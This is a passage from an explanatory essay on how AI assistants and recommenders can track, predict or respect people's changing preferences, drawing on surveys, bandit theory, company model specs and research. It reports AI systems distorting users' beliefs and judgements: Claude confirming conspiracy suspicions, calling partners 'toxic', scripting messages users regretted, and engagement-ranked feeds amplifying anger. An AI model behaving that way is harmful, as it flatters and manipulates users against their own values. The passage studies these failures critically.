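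Human professions already work a little like this. A doctor tells her patient the truth, gets his consent, keeps his secrets and refuses to do certain things even if he begs. She doesn't calculate a weighted average of his past and future selves. Such norms could address much of what went wrong with Bob. A video service might have a duty not to change people's convictions to make them easier to please, while a personal trainer would have permission to nag within limits the client had set. Because the two jobs come with different expectations, the service and the trainer needn't behave the same way even when the numbers are identical.

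Alice would probably get a sensible answer as well. When she asks for fast food, the assistant could remind her what she told it earlier and ask whether she still wants to be held to it. If she had made the refusal binding, with a waiting period before she could cancel it, the assistant would enforce that period. It wouldn't have to predict what she would eventually endorse, and it wouldn't matter whether her preferences had changed overnight or over ten years.

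The proposal leaves a lot to be settled by negotiation. People disagree about how paternalistic a doctor should be, and "assistant" is a much newer and vaguer role than "doctor". The negotiated norms could also be bad, particularly if the companies that build the systems do most of the negotiating. Widespread use of AI may also gradually change what people expect of it. Even an assistant that follows good norms could fail to help someone who sincerely asks for something she would regret.

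But the norms don't have to identify the best outcome, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that there may be no definitive best outcome when preferences change. They take some comfort in the fact that people help each other acceptably all the time without a theory of changing selves. A friend who knew Alice well would probably comment on the fast food once, and then might or might not order it with her.

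## Repeated surveys of moral judgement: how preferences move, and when a learner can follow or predict them

Bob became a conspiracy theorist because a video service changed what he wanted, but people also change their answers to moral questions when nobody is trying to influence them. In a survey described in *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants choose which of two patients should get a kidney. One has three dependent children and a normal weight, but used to have a drink a day and has two convictions for violent crime. The other is obese and childless, but didn't drink and has no convictions. Someone who chooses the parent on Monday and the other patient on Thursday may have thought harder about it in between, or may just have been tired.

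Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Each choice described both patients using the same eight features, such as years on the waiting list and years of life the transplant would add. Six choices came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, including 132 who completed all five. The results cover these 404 people.

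On average, people gave an answer other than their usual one 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when one patient was better in seven of the eight respects, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided.

### Noise or second thoughts?

These figures don't show that anyone's preferences changed. Suppose a woman picks the patient who is a parent 85% of the time, and that tendency never changes. She will still depart from her usual answer 15% of the time.

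The researchers argue that the instability is more than random noise, because people were less stable when they found a comparison difficult, considered more facts or deliberated for longer. However, noise would also produce more reversals in difficult cases. A moment's distraction can change someone's choice between two patients who seem almost equally deserving, but it is unlikely to make anyone pick a patient whose case is weaker in almost every way.

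Comparing repeats within a session with repeats between sessions would help show whether people's views had changed. A session took about 22 minutes, so few people can have rethought their values before a comparison came up again. If the woman disagreed with herself 18% of the time within a session and 30% between Monday and Thursday, the extra 12 points would suggest that her view had moved. The survey's measure of stability pools both kinds of repeat, so it can't show this difference.

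The researchers also looked for changes in how people weighed the facts. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and measured how often the models from two sessions would pick the same patient, after allowing for chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (the correlation was −0.12). Some disagreement will come from the fitting itself, because a model that estimates eight weights from 60 choices will come out a little differently each time, even for someone whose preferences haven't changed. The differences will be larger for someone who answers erratically, which may partly explain why people with unstable answers also tended to have unstable models.

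The survey doesn't give a meaningful count of people whose way of deciding shifted. It puts 202 of the 404 in the "model unstable" half, but the researchers divided people at the median, so about half would have landed there however small the shifts were. They divided people by the stability of their answers in the same way, which gives four groups:

| Answers | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions | What might explain it |
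|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They started with few facts and relied more and more on the most important one | A view becoming settled, or fatigue |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They started with more facts, then narrowed down in the same way | The same |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They went on using many facts, with little change | Careful weighing of hard cases, or views not yet formed |
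| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They went on using many facts, but changed how much each one counted | Views not yet formed, a fresh approach to each case, or inattention |

The evidence for the last group's pattern is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a strong correlation (0.74) between session number and how far these people's weights had shifted. But their measure adds up all the changes since the first session, so it can never go down and would rise even if the weights were fluctuating at random.

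The narrowing in the first two groups is the closest thing in the data to reflection. Someone who starts by considering eight facts may work out that the number of years a patient would gain matters most to her, or she may be bored and looking for a shortcut. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so future studies should also collect people's reasons. Showing people their answers from the first and last sessions and asking which they stand by would test reflective endorsement directly, which the survey didn't do.

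But her own account of how she decides might not settle it. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. Surprisingly, the ratings matched the fitted models least well among the people with the most stable answers. They said many facts mattered to them, but their choices depended on only a few.

Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on other choices by the same person. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both senses than for people stable in both. Predictions also got worse over time. In the researchers' regression for networks trained on the first session, the error rate rises from about 27% after ten questions to about 31% after 240 questions for people unstable in both senses, and from about 15% to about 17% for people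 stable in both.

So most of the difference between the groups is there from the start, and over these few days a designer would gain more from dealing with inconsistent answers than from updating the model. That could easily be different over ten years. People who finished the survey took a little over eight days on average, and participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, without being accountable to a patient.

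### The cost of keeping up

A system might not need to know why preferences change if it can keep up with them. Computer scientists study this as a bandit problem. At each step, a learner picks one of K options and gets a noisy rating of that option only. Each option's average rating lies between 0 and 1 and can change over time. The learner's regret is how far it falls short, in total, of picking the best option at every step.

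Write μₜ(*k*) for the average rating of option *k* at step *t*. Over T steps, the total variation is

V = the sum, from *t* = 1 to T − 1, of the largest change |μₜ₊₁(*k*) − μₜ(*k*)| in any option.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, proved that the lowest regret a learner can guarantee is of order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to a factor that grows slowly with K. Ignoring K and the constants, this is (V/T)^(1/3) per step.

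The cube root comes from a trade-off between remembering and forgetting. If the learner relies on its last *w* ratings, noise causes an error of about 1/√*w*, which favours a long memory. But preferences move by V/T per step on average, so a memory of *w* steps is out of date by up to about *w*V/T, which favours a short one. The two errors are equal when *w* = (T/V)^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues' method restarts from scratch after roughly that many steps.

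Suppose a music service chooses between jazz and folk for a listener 10,000 times. If her rating of jazz jumps from 0 to 1 once and nothing else changes, V = 1. The service should remember about 464 songs, and the formula gives a loss of about 0.05 per song. If her rating moves by 0.01 after every song, V is about 100. The service can rely on only about 22 songs, and the loss rises to about 0.22 per song. Preferences that change abruptly but rarely can therefore be easier to follow than those that change constantly in small steps.

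Ratings must stay between 0 and 1, so a rating that moves by 0.01 with every song has to reverse direction at least once every 100 songs. Over the 10,000 songs, the listener goes from hating jazz to loving it and back dozens of times. If her rating instead rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the same 10,000 songs, V would be 1, just as for the single jump. Preferences are hard to track when they move a lot in total, and small steps can add up to a lot of movement.

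The formula also describes the worst pattern of change that a given V allows. In Besbes and colleagues' proof, that pattern consists of many small reversals, each too slight for the learner to detect before the next one, rather than a single jump. If the learner knows that preferences will change only a fixed number of times, some methods achieve regret of order √T, or about 0.01 per step here.

In *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, Jia, Xie and colleagues (2023) show that knowing preferences never jump doesn't improve a learner's worst case, because a continuous path can rise and fall in ways that are as hard to follow as jumps. The worst case does improve if the rate of change can't shift suddenly either, so that a rising rating has to level off before it falls. The regret is then of order T^(3/5).

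| What the learner can assume about 10,000 choices | Worst-case loss per choice, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of changes, of any size | 0.01 |
| Continuous change with no sudden turns | 0.025 |
| Continuous change with a total variation of 1 | 0.05 |
| Any change with a total variation of 1, including jumps | 0.05 |
| No step larger than 0.01 | 0.22 |

The constants differ from row to row, so the table is only a rough guide. The last row covers gradual change in the ordinary sense, where preferences can move only so far from one step to the next. *On Slowly-varying Non-stationary Bandits* (Krishnamurthy and Gopalan, 2021) studies this limit. If no rating moves by more than δ at a time, the worst-case loss is of order δ^(1/3) per step, which is again 0.22 when δ = 0.01. On its own, a guarantee that changes are small helps the learner less than a guarantee that they are rare.

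Some changes don't matter for tracking. If the listener is miserable for a week and rates everything lower, the service should keep playing what it played before. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) makes this precise by measuring only the gap between each option and the best one. It then doesn't matter how abruptly the ratings change, provided the gaps change smoothly.

### Checking on what she gave up

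A learner that does well when preferences are fixed is likely to do badly when they change, because it soon stops trying the options that did poorly. If the listener rejected jazz in January and the service never plays it again, nothing she does will show that she would like it in June. Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove that the better a learner does in the stable case, the more regret it must incur on some problem with at most two changes.

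Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, finds that even when every rating is perfectly accurate, the learner has to keep checking options that might have improved while it wasn't trying them. A music service that does this will play an unwanted song now and then, but an assistant may offer wine to someone who gave up drinking. It would usually be better to ask her occasionally whether she still wants to avoid alcohol, though asking can itself tempt her.

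People usually choose between things rather than rate them from 0 to 1. Learning from choices between pairs has its own theory, which also measures change either by counting how often preferences switch or by adding up how far they move, as *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) does. If preferences switch rarely or move little, the learner can follow them about as well as it can with ratings.

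A learner might do better by ignoring changes that don't matter. Suppose someone's ranking of three restaurants flips at random from day to day, between Thai first, Italian second and Greek third, and the reverse. The Italian restaurant is always almost as good to her as her favourite, while the other two are sometimes far worse. An assistant that always booked the Italian would do very well.

Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, prove that the learner can't tell from her choices which restaurant is safe, because over time each one wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. In such a case, any learner can lose at least an eighth of a point per choice on average. They also show that a learner can ignore the harmless changes if preferences always satisfy two consistency conditions, which constrain how the strengths of different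 preferences relate to each other. This woman's preferences violate one of them, since she barely prefers the Thai to the Italian or the Italian to the Greek, but strongly prefers the Thai to the Greek.

She could tell the assistant about the Italian restaurant in one sentence. The theorem applies only to what a learner can infer from choices between pairs, and it is a good reason to let people give the learner other kinds of information.

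All these results assume many choices with feedback after each. For the 300 choices in five kidney sessions, with V = 1, the formula gives a loss of about 0.15 per choice, three times the loss for 10,000 choices. Ines will decide about adopting perhaps once, so a learner would have no series of choices to track.

The results also assume that the person's preferences would change in the same way whatever the learner did, which isn't true of Bob. Regret is measured against whatever the person prefers at each moment, so a perfect tracker would follow the preference Pettigrew's woman has at 1:05 pm, when she wants to stay on social media. Tracking lets a system know what someone currently wants, but gives it no reason to think she would endorse it.

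### When should a system forget?

Developers who train language models on people's preferences face the same trade-off. Direct preference optimization, a common method, makes a model more likely to give the answers people preferred and less likely to give the ones they rejected. The standard version weights old and new comparisons equally.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son and colleagues, 2024) gives older comparisons less weight. Other papers, including *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), assume that some of the recorded preferences are wrong and make training less sensitive to them. Suppose a participant in the kidney survey favours patients with children in 80 comparisons, then patients without children in the next 20. If each comparison counts for 5% less than the one after it, the last 20 have a total weight of about 12.8, against about 7.1 for the first 80, and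 a model trained this way would follow her new view. A method designed for data in which a fifth of the answers are mistakes could treat the last 20 as mistakes and keep her old view.

Either could be right. She may have changed her mind about parents, or she may have misread the labels all evening. *Moral Change or Noise?* points out that discounting suits legitimate changes and robustness suits noise, but neither method can be used to determine which has occurred. Discounting also favours any change that lasts, whatever caused it. If a company spent a month talking her out of her old view, discounting would favour the new one.

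### Do people see it coming?

The learner in the bandit problem can follow changing preferences without predicting them, but someone who adopts a child or joins the police has to decide before finding out how their own preferences will change.

People seem to underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and favourite things. Some compared themselves with how they had been ten years earlier, and others predicted how they would be in ten years. People of all ages predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. On average, participants in one study would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago.

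Later work suggests that the effect varies between cultures. Haas and Omura (2022), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, found a larger gap between remembered and predicted change among Americans than among Japanese people. Americans also tended to think more negatively about their past, which would make them feel they had changed more.

That points to a weakness in the original design, which compares predictions with memories. People may exaggerate how different they used to be. Quoidbach and his co-authors partly answered this by looking at a separate study that had tested the same people's personalities about ten years apart. The changes in that study were about as large as the ones Quoidbach's participants remembered.

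A less obvious problem is that someone can expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a man rates the importance of tradition to him at 4 out of 7, and thinks he is equally likely to rate it at 3 or 5 in ten years. If a survey asks for his future rating, his best single answer is 4. The researcher will record a predicted change of zero, but ten years later the man will correctly report a change of one point. He was under no illusion, because he expected to change all along. This objection is weaker for the questions about favourites, where people only had to say whether a favourite would be different.

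### Pottery or Spanish

The man's answer illustrates a general fact about learning. Suppose Joan can take an evening class in pottery or in Spanish. She knows Spanish would be worth 6 to her. She has never tried pottery, and thinks it is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, so she values it at 5 for now. She could find out which by attending a free introductory session.

After the session, she will value pottery at either 10 or 0. The average is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is her present valuation. Whatever evidence she might get, her present valuation equals the average of her possible later valuations, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, as long as her probabilities are consistent and she updates them by Bayes' rule. If she expected the evidence to raise her valuation on average, she should raise it now.

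She can foresee that her ranking will probably reverse, even though she can't foresee a rise in her average valuation of pottery. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that pottery would be worth 7 to her and a 20% chance that it would be worth −3, because she might hate getting her hands dirty in front of strangers. Its expected value is still 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−3) = 5, so she prefers Spanish now, but she can be 80% sure that she would prefer pottery after the free session.

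| What an assistant could do | Expected value for Joan |
|---|---|
| Enrol her in Spanish | 6 |
| Enrol her in pottery, which she would probably prefer after trying it | 5 |
| Book the free session and let her choose afterwards | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 |

If any system that extrapolates preferences works out what Joan would most probably want once she knew more, and acts on that immediately, it does worse by her own standards than if it had followed her uninformed preference. Yudkowsky's spread would reflect the 20% chance that the forecast is wrong, but not how bad that mistake would be for her. The system should weigh all the preferences she might end up with, or help her find out which one she has.

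A system that knows more than Joan can foresee changes that she can't. In the earlier case, she thinks pottery is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to her, so she values it at 5. An assistant with records of many similar beginners may be 90% sure that she would love it. It then expects her valuation to rise to 9 on average, while she expects no rise. But if it tells her this and she trusts it, her valuation rises to 9 straight away, and from then on neither of them expects it to rise or fall on average. The assistant could foresee the change only because it had information that she lacked.

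Ines's case is harder, because a transformative experience may teach her something no adviser could tell her and would also change her values. The argument assumes that Joan's values stay the same and that she only learns more about what satisfies them.

That assumption makes predictable drift especially significant. Suppose Joan has taken everything she knows into account and values pottery at 5, but expects to value it at 9 on average after a term of classes. She can't just be expecting to learn that pottery is good, or she would already value it more. She may expect the classes to change her tastes, since people often grow fond of what they spend time on. Or she may expect to reason badly. A perfect Bayesian would allow for a teacher who mentions only the students who loved pottery, but Joan might gradually forget to.

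So a person who can foresee her preferences drifting has reason to ask what is causing the drift. It isn't always a reason for concern. Giang, for example, looks forward to valuing jokes more, although he may learn nothing new about them.

A system could apply a similar check to its own influence. If it predicts that a month of its messages will make Joan keener on pottery, it can tell her so and give its reasons. If she becomes keener at once, the messages would probably have worked by informing her. If she hears all the reasons and believes the prediction but is no keener, something else about the messages would be changing her mind. The check would fail if she didn't trust the system, or if she needed practice to appreciate pottery, as Callard's student does with classical music.

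## Assistants and recommenders that aim at considered wants

Most requests to an AI assistant are easier to handle than predicting how a term of pottery would change Joan. She might want directions to the class, or a polite email to the teacher. She may overlook something, but she would need only a few minutes' thought to reach her considered preference.

### The next thing to do

Paul Christiano, who led research on aligning language models at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, wanted AI systems to aim at this shorter range. In essays such as *Corrigibility* (2017), he describes a system that chooses each action by what its user would want it to do now if she thought about it. He and other alignment researchers have called these wants her short-term preferences on reflection. They are short-term because they are about what the system should do next, though her reasons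 for them can be long-term.

Suppose Nora asks an assistant to format her thesis bibliography the night before the deadline. If she thought about it, she would also want to know that a journal has retracted one of the papers she cites. She wouldn't want the assistant to rewrite her conclusion without telling her. The assistant can infer both without knowing whether she'll be glad in ten years that she wrote the thesis.

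The assistant has little to predict, partly because a few minutes of imagined thought will rarely change Nora's values. It mostly has to correct oversights, as Fred's friend does with the boxes. Nora can also correct the assistant. Suppose it is right about what she wants 95% of the time. If it carries out a twenty-step plan alone, and every step has to be right, the plan has about a 36% chance of being what she wants. If she checks each step before the next one, she'll have to correct about one of them.

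Christiano also relies on wants that nearly everyone shares, whatever else they want. People want to know what a system is doing, to be able to stop it, and not to be misled by it. A system that got only these wants right could be badly wrong about Nora's thesis and still help her find and fix its mistake. Her preferences also don't need to change gradually. If she gives up the thesis overnight, her requests the next day will reflect that, and the assistant can act on them.

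Critics think this overlooks the effects of using such systems for years. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about alignment, argued in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that an AI could corrupt its users' values without trying to. It might offer them options that some part of their motivation can't resist, with an effect like addiction to games or social media, but stronger. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, that small distortions can add up. Someone who acts on a judgement that isn't really hers may end up in circumstances that don't suit her, and make her next decision from there.

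Christiano could reply that people don't want anyone to corrupt their values, so a system that served their considered wants would avoid doing it. That is right, but the system would have to recognize which of its actions were corrupting. Nora might think about each of a thousand small favours and approve of it, without ever considering their combined effect on her. With the short-range target, the system doesn't need to predict what she will finally want, but it still needs to predict its own effect on her, which may be nearly as hard.

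### Sixteen minutes about apples

An assistant can avoid some guesswork by getting the person to reflect. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a language model to guide people through a conversation about what they value, then used the conversation to judge new cases on their behalf. This method gives each person their own reward model (a program that scores an AI system's behaviour), whereas developers usually train a single model on ratings from many people.

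In the main study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a blue character pick apples on a six-by-six grid. The grid contained four orchards, each belonging to a different character, and some garbage that earned the blue character nothing. Participants had to decide whether it was behaving respectfully. The conversation went like this:

1. The system grouped the available scenes by similarity and showed the participant a typical scene from each group. She said whether the behaviour was respectful and why.
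2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features she was relying on and suggested others she might consider.
3. She explained why each of these did or didn't matter to her. If this changed her idea of respect, she could go back and judge the scenes again.
4. The system then looked for the scene it was least sure about and asked her to explain her answer to that one.

The system calculated its uncertainty about a scene as one minus the gap between the probabilities that the language model gave to "respectful" and "disrespectful". A scene with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about the second scene. The finished reward model was a language model that was given the whole conversation along with each new scene to judge.

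The conversation took about 16 minutes on average. Participants then labelled 50 scenes so that the researchers could check the model's judgements against those labels. For comparison, the researchers gave a similar language model the participant's examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on the labels. A second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone.

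| Method | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations, no reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful scenes, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The pooled network did no better. People meant such different things by "respectful" that only one pair of participants relied on exactly the same features. They agreed more about the car, and there simple networks with 30 labels easily beat the dialogue. The dialogue used only four examples from each person in the main study and six in the other, so it is most useful when people disagree and have little time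 to label examples.

The improvement from reflection is fairly convincing in the main study. It is less convincing with nine people, where it could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points. In the main study, the model still got nearly a third of the cases wrong on average. It would be adequate for a first draft of someone's standards, but that person should check the draft before anything important depends on it.

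### Did the dialogue find a preference or make one?

Participants labelled the 50 scenes after the conversation, so a better score doesn't show whether the dialogue uncovered standards they already had or gave them new ones. Suppose a woman starts out thinking that respect means staying in one's own orchard. The system asks whether it matters that the blue character clears up garbage before taking apples. She hadn't thought of that, likes the idea, and uses both standards when she labels the scenes. A model given the dialogue can use the garbage standard to predict her labels, while the comparison model may have no information about it. The dialogue therefore improves the score even if it gave her that standard.

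There is some evidence that it did the latter. In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions led them to revise their first idea of respect, though at least one kept their original view. Blair and colleagues see this as a strength of the method, arguing that people often have no ready-made preference in an unfamiliar situation and have to construct one from more general values. That seems right for imaginary orchards, since hardly anyone has settled views about them.

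But if reflection constructs preferences, it matters who supplies the considerations. An assistant run by a shop could hold the same kind of dialogue and suggest that respect for one's dinner guests requires more expensive wine. The customer might agree after careful thought, and the shop would then have an accurate model of a preference it had helped to create.

One could test how much the suggestions matter by giving different ones to different people. If 70% of those who heard about the garbage used it in their labels, but only 20% of the others did, the system would have given many people the idea. If both groups gave similar labels, it would more likely have helped them express something they already cared about. Asking both groups again a month later would show whether the new standard lasted.

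The method hardly extrapolates over time, because the person does the reflecting herself. The system extrapolates from a few scenes to others, and assumes that she will still hold her view when the system acts on it. In the experiment, her view had to last about another 15 minutes.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

Recommender systems get less information about what people want, since most people scroll without explaining themselves. Many rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and time spent. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this loses information at each stage. A user wants meaningful connection, the recommender records engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue, from which nobody can tell whether the user found that connection.

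Theirs is a position paper, but Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter to compare engagement with what users say they want. They published the audit in 2025 as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited about 800 users. They collected posts from each person's personalized timeline and posts the same person would have seen in a simple chronological feed. The users then answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

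Overall, people slightly preferred the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked, but for political posts they preferred the chronological feed. About 62% of the political posts that the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. So the ranking had some value by users' own standards, but it served them badly on politics, where impulse and judgement often disagree.

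Milli and her colleagues also tried ranking the posts by users' answers. This reduced anger and hostility, but they warn that it could strengthen echo chambers, because people rated posts from the other side lower.

That warning shows that an answer about one post can be far from reflective endorsement. Someone could reject each of twenty posts by people she disagrees with but still say her feed should include such people. Both are stated preferences, but the second is closer to a metapreference because it concerns how her views should form. A system that asked only about single posts would never learn it. The survey measured a quick judgement made just after reading, which is probably better evidence of what someone wants than a click but involves little thought.

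A recommender that used such answers could keep up with people's changes by asking often enough, as in the bandit problem, without having to predict them. But the posts it chooses can affect later answers, as the conspiracy videos affected Bob's ratings.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies that make AI assistants now publish long documents about how the assistants should behave. Anthropic released a new one for its Claude models in January 2026, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, described as a move away from a simple list of rules. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, being helpful means paying attention to five things:

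- immediate desires: what the person is asking for, taken neither too literally nor too liberally;
- final goals: the purpose behind the request, such as having a program that works;
- background standards: things she would expect without mentioning them, such as keeping to the same programming language;
- autonomy: her right to decide about matters within her own life;
- well-being: her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests.

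The first three are close to Christiano's target. If someone asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude notices another, it should point out the second but not necessarily fix it. Claude is also supposed to avoid assuming too much about what a person "really" wants, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

Anthropic explicitly applies reflective endorsement to dependence: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." Claude can simply write code for a user who doesn't want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. Claude can also give emotional support to a person who relies on it for that, but it should show that it cares about her having other sources of support.

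Suppose Nora tells Claude in September that she wants to become a better writer, and in March, at two in the morning, asks it to write the discussion section of her thesis. Her earlier remark is evidence that she wouldn't endorse this kind of reliance. But the thesis is her own business, and Anthropic generally wants Claude to voice its concern when it disagrees with how a user wants something done, then respect the user's wishes. The most natural reading of this guidance is that Claude should remind Nora of what she said, perhaps offer to work through the section with her, and leave the decision to her. Anthropic deliberately relies on judgement here, and another reader could reasonably expect more resistance or less.

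Little of this requires forecasting Nora's future values. Anthropic asks Claude to attend to people's long-term well-being by drawing on what people have generally learned about being a good presence in someone's life. Flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation tend to do harm, while honesty and support for a person's growth tend to help. These are claims about people in general, so they are a little like Voorhoeve's list of goods that people with very different values can recognize. An assistant can use them to avoid flattering Nora without deciding whether she should finish the thesis.

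OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the company's models, ranked by a chain of command. Users' instructions come below those of OpenAI and of developers who build products with its models. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI also tells its models to support people's connections with the wider world and not to encourage emotional reliance on the assistant.

When a person's request differs from their considered preference, OpenAI starts with a stronger presumption in favor of the request. It says its models should follow the chain of command even where some people would disagree with the result, "because we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". If models obeyed only instructions that fit the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Similar reasoning applies to a company's view of what is good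 for Nora.

Nora's considered preference still matters, but mostly to how the model helps her. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says it wants models to help people make their own best decisions, which includes understanding their goals and giving critical feedback. It also says it aims to benefit users and doesn't want models to increase revenue or time on the site in ways that don't benefit them. A model following these principles would probably behave much as Claude should. It might remind Nora of her goal, or point out that examiners expect the work to be hers, and then follow her instructions within OpenAI's rules.

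So neither company asks its models to act on a preference that the person has rejected after hearing it explained. That matches Yudkowsky's rule that human helpers should stop where their friend would no longer readily agree. Both companies give an assistant reasons to remind Alice that she asked it to refuse her fast food, but neither gives a general rule for when that earlier instruction should bind her.

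Edelman and colleagues think written principles of this kind are too loose. A document can list values, slogans and passing tastes together without marking which is which or how one supports another. They would represent values in a more structured way, so that a system could distinguish a person's reconsidering what matters to her from pressure or manipulation that has weakened her values. For instance, an assistant might learn that when someone asks about health, she means vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. The approach would be useful if it worked, but they acknowledge that it is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Loose principles also have an advantage in conversation, because Nora can argue with them.

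### One and a half million conversations

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always live up to the company's published principles. The study by Sharma and colleagues, whose authors include Anthropic staff, gives some idea of how often things go wrong. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that classifies and summarizes conversations without showing researchers what any particular user wrote.

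They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. Since it's seldom possible to tell someone's values from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. Changing someone's behaviour isn't enough to count as disempowerment, and neither is losing a skill she can do without, such as navigating by the stars once she has satellite navigation.

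| Kind of distortion | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that strangers are conspiring against the user | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | Claude pronounces a partner "toxic" and the user accepts the verdict | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | Claude scripts a message to a partner and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

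The last column includes conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so signs of distorted action can be slightly more common than severe potential for it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with under 1% for software development. At a hundred million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

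The rates are rough. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But there are only four levels, from none to severe, so a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. Small errors also matter more in rare categories. If the model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would make up over half of the severe cases involving beliefs. Counts based on signs that something happened tend to be too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never come back and tell Claude.

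Users mostly asked for the kind of answers they got, with questions like "what should I do" and "am I wrong", and seldom objected to them. In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes people voluntarily giving up judgement and Claude going along with it. Reducing flattery would therefore solve only part of the problem. Users' willingness to defer also makes some of these cases hard to judge, since a person can have good reasons to let someone else word an email. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't wrong in itself.

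The conversations that distorted beliefs usually got worse as they went on. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, a user might raise a vague suspicion about a colleague, have the assistant confirm it, extend it to a neighbour and then the police, and treat each answer as proof of the next claim. Each step was small, and the user welcomed it. Conversations about value judgements more often stayed at the same level, with the user asking for one verdict after another about the same relationship.

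### Thumbs up

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of users' beliefs, judgements or actions. The share was below average where there were signs that users had made judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values, but still above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

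The study compares different conversations, each rated once, and doesn't follow the same people over time, so it doesn't show that people enjoy a conversation and regret it later. Anthropic comes close to that reading when it contrasts how users see these exchanges in the moment with how they experience them afterwards. The researchers also often identified distorted judgements and actions by looking for expressions of regret, so worse ratings for those conversations aren't surprising. People who choose to rate a conversation may be unusual too.

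Some of the regret is still real. Users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude came back and wrote "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their own intuition. They wanted the draft when they asked for it, but soon disowned it by standards they seem to have held all along. An assistant aiming at Christiano's target should have been able to avoid many of these cases just by realizing that someone writing to her husband during a quarrel would, if she thought about it, want to sound like herself.

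Training assistants on users' ratings could make them do this more often. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people are expected to like them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over someone's judgement, and had Claude produce 32 answers to each. They then selected the answer the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets. The share of selected answers that took over someone's judgement barely changed as the sets grew, so the model neither favoured nor penalised such answers much. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so the result suggests that those aims don't reliably protect a person's own judgement, at least on prompts chosen to be difficult.

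Potential for distortion also became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The researchers can't tell whether this was due to the new Claude models released at about that time, a change in who was giving ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

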